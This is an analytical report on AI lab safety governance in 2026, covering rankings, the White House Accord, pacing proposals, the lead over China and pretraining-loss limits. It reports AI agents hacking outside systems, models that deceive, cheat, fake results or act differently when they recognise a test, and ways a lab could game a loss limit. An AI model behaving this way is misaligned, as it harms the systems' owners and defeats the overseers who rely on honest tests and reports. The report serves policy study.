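The index has limits. It covers evidence only up to 3 June, so it missed the summer's incidents. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute that grades it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba still scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, a Chinese lab that did answer.

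It is hard to find a lab that clearly changed its conduct because of a ranking. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between editions after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which is consistent with the institute's hopes. But the institute notes that Meta and four other labs were publishing or updating frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The four highest-ranked companies had all weakened their pledges to pause, and xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. So far, the labs seem more willing to improve their documents than to accept limits that could make them lose a lead.

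Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have influenced the models it covers. Apart from concern for its reputation, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because customers have little use for an agent that fakes its results. Rankings might influence a lab most when they measure something its customers already want.

Rankings can also encourage labs to aim only to be no worse than average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tries to avoid this by also proposing a minimum standard for safeguards, which a lab can fail even if most of its rivals do too. FAR.AI compared how much an attacker would have to spend to get past the safeguards of four leading models, and found large differences. The proposed standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a lab would struggle to argue that it is impossible to meet.

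### Concealment, polish and accusation

Fear of looking reckless can also lead a lab to hide incidents. Suppose admitting an incident would do a lab 4 units of harm, and getting caught hiding it would do 10. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, hiding the incident does only 2.5 units of harm on average, so the lab is better off keeping quiet. It is better off admitting the incident only if the chance of getting caught is above 40%.

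Google's silence about its agents' break-ins fits this pattern, although the company gave a different reason. Disclosure by employees is one of the main ways such secrets come out. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well but criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. These practices make exposure less likely, which gives a company less reason to be honest.

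The most open lab may also suffer for having given critics and prosecutors something to quote. But Barnett and King cite research in which companies that gave out information freely after an accident faced milder sanctions. They also quote a city manager who feared an Exxon chemical plant less after touring it, partly because the company had been honest with him. He had seen reassuring safety precautions, though, and a lab that opens its records and finds hundreds of rogue agents can't expect the same reaction.

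Another temptation is to improve whatever outsiders can see. A lab might train a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, or prepare it for a well-known safety test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but outsiders then have to trust Gray Swan about what the questions measure.

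Rivals are often the best judges of whether a lab is careless, but they also gain if the public believes it is. When Anthropic's recruits tell other companies where those companies fell short, they may be both spreading a good practice and promoting their new employer. Amodei says Anthropic's warnings about AI have led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its favour. A shared reputation discourages labs from calling each other careless, because people who hear that one lab's AI is dangerous may conclude that every lab's AI is. It could also keep labs quiet about a rival's real failures.

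Protected reporting and outside audits address different parts of the problem. In the example above, a lab would also do better to admit an incident if it lost less than 2.5 by doing so, perhaps because it could report in confidence or receive a lighter penalty for coming forward. INPO works partly in this way. Its reports are shared only among the companies, so operators can be frank and nobody can use the criticism to win customers. But the public then has to trust people it cannot check, which would be a lot to ask on behalf of AI labs in 2026.

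Audits raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in labs to verify safety commitments and report incidents, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. King and Lenox argued similarly that self-regulation in the chemical industry probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. Evaluators invited by a lab are informed but cannot impose penalties, and the lab can decline to invite them back. By contrast, Devanney says that a nuclear operator that shut out INPO's inspectors would soon have trouble getting insurance.

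## What did the labs agree to in the autumn of 2026, and who stayed outside?

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development. Seventeen days later their companies signed a White House agreement together with Meta and Nvidia, but it doesn't require any of them to slow down. Anthropic has since put some limits on itself. No Chinese lab signed the agreement.

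### What employees asked for in July

The September calls took their slogan from *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies. The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down if they needed time to deal with new risks, improve security or strengthen oversight, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

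The employees wrote that that option doesn't exist today because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They wrote that countries are under the same pressure. So even if the US government could hold back every American lab, it would hesitate to do so while other countries' labs carried on. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

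Many of the signatories hold senior posts, including Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer company. Amodei was the only chief executive among the twenty people listed first. Their signatures didn't commit their employers to anything, but people in these posts help decide what their companies train and when.

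John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, though the statement included no such request.

Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported in mid-July that the heads of three labs, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, had each published a plan for regulating AI. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the US government's role.

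### Nine hours on 12 September

In early September, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

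At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models became critically capable.

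His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier lab would accept embedded evaluators. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify both sides' compliance. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, whatever other labs did.

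About an hour later Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was right but the details needed working through. Berkowitz's account of the day includes no response from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

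An endorsement is a commitment only if it names something the company will do, so that others can check whether it did. Musk and Hassabis named no such action. Altman went a little further, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. ABC News also reports that he didn't think OpenAI needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei's own firm promise was about who could enter Anthropic's offices, while the slower development in his plan depended on other labs or governments.

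When OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, investors who hoped to sell their shares had to wait. But the company was still raising money from private investors, so it gave up less than it might seem. Private companies also have to disclose less about their risks than listed ones.

Berkowitz suggested that the endorsements might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by somebody else. The labs could have that motive and still be sincerely alarmed, but it means their enthusiasm for pacing could fade if Congress lost interest.

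### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman was at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Basu reported that the company used the event to announce products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent.

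The accord is about a page long, with another page for signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through it almost clause by clause. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, along with regular meetings.

| Part of the Accord | What each company agreed to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack systems | Which tests to run, and which results should stop a release |
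| Internal checking team | Empower a team to ensure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can overrule executives |
| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator judge whether the controls work | How much access the assessor gets, and whether the public sees the findings |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports and ensure that problems get fixed | What happens if the committee and the executives disagree |
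| Regular meetings | Meet the other signatories to update safety standards and best practices | How often to meet, and whether anyone must adopt the results |

The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these measures into law over time, but that they were committed to them either way. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the words about hacking to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

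The Accord creates no regulator, fine or deadline, and nobody has the job of enforcing it. If Meta never hired an auditor, the other five companies could complain but could not force it to. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI for harm. That wouldn't cover a lab that skipped its audit. Duball also noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers and so might have been able to act on a broken public promise.

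The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. So OpenAI already had people who could see trouble coming. A checking team with real power, and a board committee that heard its warnings directly, might have changed the outcome, but each company decides for itself how much power to give them.

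The Accord has no clause on the pace of development or the readability of models' reasoning. A lab could double its rate of progress and switch to latent reasoning without violating the Accord, as long as it kept some form of controls and audits. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The outside assessment does resemble them, but a company could satisfy that clause with one short visit a year.

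The agreement still has some practical use. Meta and xAI now have the same written duties as the labs that have said more about safety, and a customer or journalist can ask any of the six companies who its auditor is. At the White House, Zuckerberg and Amodei called the agreement a start. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated it as complete, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

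### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, when a law looked more likely. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and would take control in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill to address public fears about AI.

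In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlines legislation with five elements:

- a duty to assess the risks of commercial models;
- tests and audits;
- outside evaluators working inside the labs;
- speed limits, so that AI doesn't take over its own development completely;
- a slower pace at the frontier as a whole.

The Accord contains weaker, voluntary versions of the measures on assessing, testing and auditing models. It has nothing like the speed limits or the pacing, which would disadvantage a leading lab the most.

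Amodei still opposes a complete stop. He considers it infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the technology's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

The company has also taken what he calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and it hopes to formalise them over time. It had already begun working with embedded evaluators when the essay appeared, and that day it paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic gives up revenue by limiting what customers can buy, but the pause doesn't necessarily limit what the company trains or uses internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

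A law is far from certain. Stanton notes that most AI legislation in the United States has stalled and that the White House might not welcome a Democratic bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. Technology can also change faster than Congress acts, and in September Johnson said that such change had helped make an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete.

### Promises and actions by December

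The labs' promises vary a good deal in how specific they are, and so do the steps they are known to have taken.

| Company | Response to the call for pacing | Specific promises | Known steps by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the call | Embedded evaluators and the Accord | Began work with embedded evaluators, paused general release of new advanced models, published its pretraining loss |
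| OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators, no listing in 2026 and the Accord | Put off its listing, published its pretraining loss, proposed common limits |
| Google | Endorsed the direction | The Accord | No slowdown announced |
| xAI | Agreed | The Accord | No slowdown announced |
| Meta | None recorded on 12 September | The Accord | No slowdown announced |
| Nvidia | None recorded on 12 September | The Accord | None known |

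A company may have hired an auditor or set up a board committee without announcing it. The Accord has no deadline, so a company that has done neither isn't late.

The labs also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and by 1 December Gray Swan was testing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and xAI's Grok 4.7. These releases don't show that anyone broke a promise, because pacing doesn't mean halting. But nobody agreed on a rate in September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labs were moving more slowly than they otherwise would have.

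The limited evidence on speed suggests that development accelerated instead. METR's assessment in October, a month after Amodei's first essay, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But that figure mostly reflects work done before the essay, and Anthropic's strongest measure came only at the end of November.

ABC News names three obstacles to a coordinated slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from Trump. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested the industry could change how it defines success. Airlines are proud of arriving on time and not crashing, he said, while people tolerate significant failures from AI. Airlines also have regulators who can ground a plane, which probably explains much of their caution.

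### Labs outside the truce

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese labs did not sign the Accord, an agreement between the US government and American companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had already signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. Those commitments cover safety teams, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and transparency. But in September 2026 Berkowitz observed that nobody in China had the same doubts about speed.

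Several labs outside the Accord, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and France's Mistral, publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. The Accord's controls depend on a developer being able to monitor a model in use and fix what goes wrong. The developer can do neither when people run copies on their own computers. An attacker who can download a model as capable as Claude also has less need to get past Claude's safeguards. But as long as downloadable models are weaker than the best ones, restraint by the frontier labs still keeps the most dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

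Some American companies are outside as well. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Thinking Machines did not sign either, even though its chief scientist had signed the employees' statement.

Newcomers matter more if the leaders slow down. An entrant that is a year behind and develops at the leaders' usual speed will catch up in two years if the leaders drop to half speed. Investors could find such a company attractive because its rivals had agreed to hold back.

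Nvidia could discourage this, since a newcomer needs many chips and Nvidia sells the most sought-after ones. But the Accord doesn't ask Nvidia to withhold chips from companies that ignore its terms. Withholding them would cost Nvidia sales and raise questions of competition law.

### How long would a lead last?

A slowdown can be worthwhile even if outsiders don't join, as long as they are far enough behind. In September Amodei wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If American labs slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

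The arithmetic is simple. Suppose American labs are L months ahead, meaning that Chinese labs would need L months at normal speed to reach the level the Americans have today. The Americans slow to a fraction f of normal speed and the Chinese do not. Each month the Chinese labs gain one month of normal progress and the American labs gain f, so the gap shrinks by 1 − f. The lead therefore lasts:

L/(1 − f) months

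With a lead of six months, the results are:

| American speed | Months until the lead is gone | American progress in that time, in months at normal speed | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 24 | 18 | 6 months |
| 50% of normal | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| 25% of normal | 8 | 2 | 6 months |
| Complete halt | 6 | 0 | 6 months |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, and it always equals the lead. A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a sharp one, but both delay AI by six months in total. Democratic countries acting alone would therefore need a lead of one to two years to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

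They could gain more time if Chinese progress slowed as well. If Chinese labs move at a fraction g of normal speed, the lead lasts L/(g − f) months. If export controls on chips held Chinese labs to 75% of normal speed while American labs ran at 50%, the six-month lead would last 24 months and AI would arrive 12 months later. If Chinese labs sped up to 125% instead, the lead would last only eight months and the delay would be four months.

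This explains why Amodei wants to keep export controls while also seeking an agreement with China. The two aims could conflict because a government whose companies cannot buy the best chips may see a proposed speed limit as another attempt to keep it behind.

No government would plan to use up its whole lead. If the United States insisted on staying at least two months ahead, a six-month lead would allow only four months of delay. The size of the lead is also uncertain. If American labs believed they were six months ahead but were only three, working at half speed would use up their lead in six months instead of twelve. The formula assumes steady speeds, so recursive self-improvement would make it even less reliable, and a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI was improving itself quickly.

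### An incident hotline with China

Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit in September. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House then took to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit.

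A hotline would let one government warn the other that AI agents had escaped from a lab, or ask whether a cyberattack was deliberate. That could prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis. But a hotline wouldn't restrict what either country builds, so it wouldn't protect an American lab that slowed down.

Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought the most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. An agreement to test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest.

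He argued that even this last agreement would do little harm to either side's strategic position, because both would still be moving fairly fast. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The formula for the lead supports his argument. If both countries slow to the same fraction of normal speed, the gap between them stops shrinking and the delay can continue for as long as the agreement does. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure how fast an AI system is improving.

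### Regulatory capture and self-policing

Sacks responded to the events of 12 September by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules in their own favour, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

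The suspicion is reasonable on its face. Suppose evaluators, audits and risk reports cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, and half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to comply with such rules better than almost anyone who might challenge them.

The charge doesn't fully fit Amodei's proposals, however. They are aimed at frontier companies, which excludes most start-ups, and a speed limit would hold back the leaders first. Anthropic has also met part of the dare by pausing general releases without waiting for a law. OpenAI has done less, although Altman had said the company didn't need to wait.

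The dare is also a poor test of sincerity, because a lab in an assurance game would prefer that everyone slow down but would still refuse to do so alone. A sincere lab could decline by citing the argument Sacks himself promoted that Saturday, that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up.

Other critics think the government has asked too little of the labs. The Accord leaves the policing to companies that profit from moving fast, which is a problem if Dave Karpf is right about the dangers of a largely unregulated race. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that AI's risks would fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race, because the American people bear the consequences of the labs' decisions.

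Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to "get into" them. That argument supports choosing expert inspectors more than it supports having none. Londono (2026) defended the Accord more cautiously in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can also start on voluntary measures while Congress is still debating.

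Amodei, the most prominent signatory, largely agrees with the critics on this question. Stanton reports that Amodei's November essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The chemical industry's record with Responsible Care gives his warning some support.

Any law would have to choose between the two complaints when deciding whether to exempt small developers. An exemption would answer much of the worry about regulatory capture, but it would also let a small developer reach the frontier without any of the safeguards. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by tying the duties to a model's capabilities instead of the company's revenue, although a start-up with a very capable model would then face the full expense of complying.

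Courts can act before Congress does. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, brought under California's computer-crime law. According to the complaint, Duball reports, OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. If the court agrees that autonomy is no defense, labs that never signed the Accord could also face claims in California over their agents' actions.

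## Can a shared limit on AI development be measured and checked?

The leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 didn't name a speed. To hold one another to a limit, labs would need a quantity they can all measure the same way, and someone they trust to check the measurements. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed pretraining loss as that quantity and published OpenAI's figures. Anthropic published its figures twelve days later, along with reasons to doubt that loss alone would be enough.

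### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, comes from a model's predictions on text it has not seen. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, look up the probability that the model gave to that token after reading everything before it. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

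log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. A model that was certain of every token and always right would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average.

Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models read "I" and then predict the other three words, with these invented probabilities:

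| Next token | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| **Perplexity** | 4.6 | 3.4 |

A perplexity of 4.6 means the weaker model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Code is usually easier to predict than conversation, and OpenAI's recent models have a log-perplexity below 1 on the company's own code.

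Loss appeals to people who want to pace AI because they can measure it without deciding in advance which skills to test. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from better compression, so a measure of compression could serve as a shared benchmark no matter how much of the development process AI takes over. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

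*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower loss does not always give more right answers, because loss also depends on confidence. For example, a model that gets eight of ten yes-or-no questions right and is always 60% confident has a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.59. Another model gets nine right with 99% confidence but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of one in 1,000. Its loss is 0.70, which is worse, although it makes half as many mistakes. Such cases matter less when loss is averaged over a large body of text, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences.

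### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and gives the loss of each one's base model (the model after pretraining). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is huge. An unreleased internal model is even further ahead.

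Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. There is no mathematical reason for anything to change at that level. Pachocki extrapolated the window from recent progress, and he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be or whether labs are testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This unpredictability supports caution, but it also makes any particular stopping point hard to defend.

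Pachocki wants labs to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to test them and how to challenge the arguments for their safety. He also proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would then set a new limit and milestone.

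The milestone suits a limit on loss. Base models with lower loss need less written reasoning, so reducing loss weakens the monitors that labs now rely on. The limit would hold back that weakening while researchers looked for a replacement.

Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, which other measurements should count, or who would decide that labs had met the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety policies, wrote in a comment on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, labs that reached the limit would have to wait indefinitely or cross it on weak evidence, and commercial pressure would favour crossing.

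Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He connected it to the White House Accord, under which the labs had promised to work on shared standards.

### How soon would OpenAI reach the window?

Two days after OpenAI published its chart, METR published an analysis of it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. For a lab whose latest base model scores 0.76, the difference is large:

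| Rate of progress | Fall per year | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

At the older rate, labs would have nearly three years to negotiate a limit at 0.70 and develop better monitors, but about five months at the newer rate.

The newer rate is uncertain because it depends on a few models. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times the old rate, depending on how the trend is fitted. If the old rate was 0.022, falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about eight months at the low end and a little over three at the high end.

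Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Recent models train on more code, so their scores on OpenAI's code might improve more than their general ability does. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the curve, but OpenAI concedes that it had little test text the models had not already seen. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. The change could hide some early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration, but it couldn't have produced a break in 2026.

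In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) accepts the fall but offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had plenty of spare computing power, so it could then train several larger models in quick succession. If so, the rate should drop once the backlog runs out, and the window is further away than the straight line suggests. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

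No obvious change in what models can do matches the fall in loss either. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own index shows a break in its trend in early 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a longer chain of thought, so a lab can raise benchmark scores by teaching a model to reason at length while the base model stays much the same. If OpenAI relied mostly on that before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, the indexes could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell. This is plausible, but it implies that loss was a poor guide to OpenAI's progress for about three years.

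### What loss leaves out

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, "responding in kind" to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already declining. The companies used different text, so the two charts don't show which has the better base model.

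Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought a complete system for pacing would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a limit. The main weakness is that loss misses gains from large-scale reinforcement learning, which made Anthropic's models much more capable, as measured by the ECI among other things, but left their loss almost unchanged. His example is a series of Claude models with similar loss. A limit on loss would have treated the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as roughly equal, although Epoch AI scores them at 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6.

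OpenAI's models are an even stronger example. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, although their losses differed little. GPT-4.5 was a larger model, and Mowshowitz reads its base as about as good as that of the later GPT-5.5, but it scores only 137.2. If that reading is right, a limit set between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which scores almost 15 points higher.

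Pachocki had acknowledged this gap himself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he named three other problems: labs are difficult to compare, a loss figure does not indicate which specific dangers to act on, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss. Measuring loss on code rather than web pages made little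 difference, which weakens Ord's objection, at least for these models.

A limit on loss might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed labs to put all their effort into reinforcement learning. That effort could speed up the remaining half of progress.

Anthropic has generally preferred capability tests, which register progress from any source. A few days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz complained that the company had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Anthropic's plan to track how much of its research is done by AI comes closer to measuring Kaplan's main worry, unsupervised self-improvement. But each lab has to judge for itself what counts as work done by AI, and two labs could easily count it differently.

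Capability tests also have problems. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, though a base model that only predicts text has less opportunity to do so. Loss and capability tests fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both.

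A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to define but might not restrict much. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Better methods have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. Loss reflects better pretraining methods, so one METR employee considered it a more promising basis for pacing than compute alone.

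### How a lab could get around a limit

Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI policy, objected to the proposal the day it appeared because labs count tokens differently. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. In the example above, suppose another lab's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". A model could give "choc" a probability of 0.125 and "olate" a probability of 0.8 after it. These multiply to 0.10, so the model predicts the text exactly as well as the weaker one in the table. But its total is divided by four tokens instead of three, so its log-perplexity is 1.15 instead of 1.54.

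A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic look closer to a common limit than it was, and Anthropic might have to stop earlier than an equally capable rival. Boaz Barak and two other people associated with OpenAI quickly replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. If both labs divide by characters instead of tokens, the two models in the example get the same score, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment in his study. Manheim also objected that a good-faith effort to agree on a rule should not leave the other parties to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

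Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it assigned zero probability to every token containing a Z, its log-perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would meet any limit on that measure.

An auditor would notice that trick, but a lab could be subtler. Suppose a base model really scores 0.70, and the lab makes it about 400 times less confident in one token out of every hundred. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so the average rises by 0.06 and the model appears to score 0.76. That increase equals the entire gap in METR's five-month calculation. If the lab chose tokens that don't matter to customers, the model might be nearly as useful as before.

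Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and examine the data to catch such tricks. Auditors might also train a suspicious model further to bring out abilities that the lab had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A lab might have a sound technical reason for training a model to predict several tokens at once, or for using data that happens to make its loss worse.

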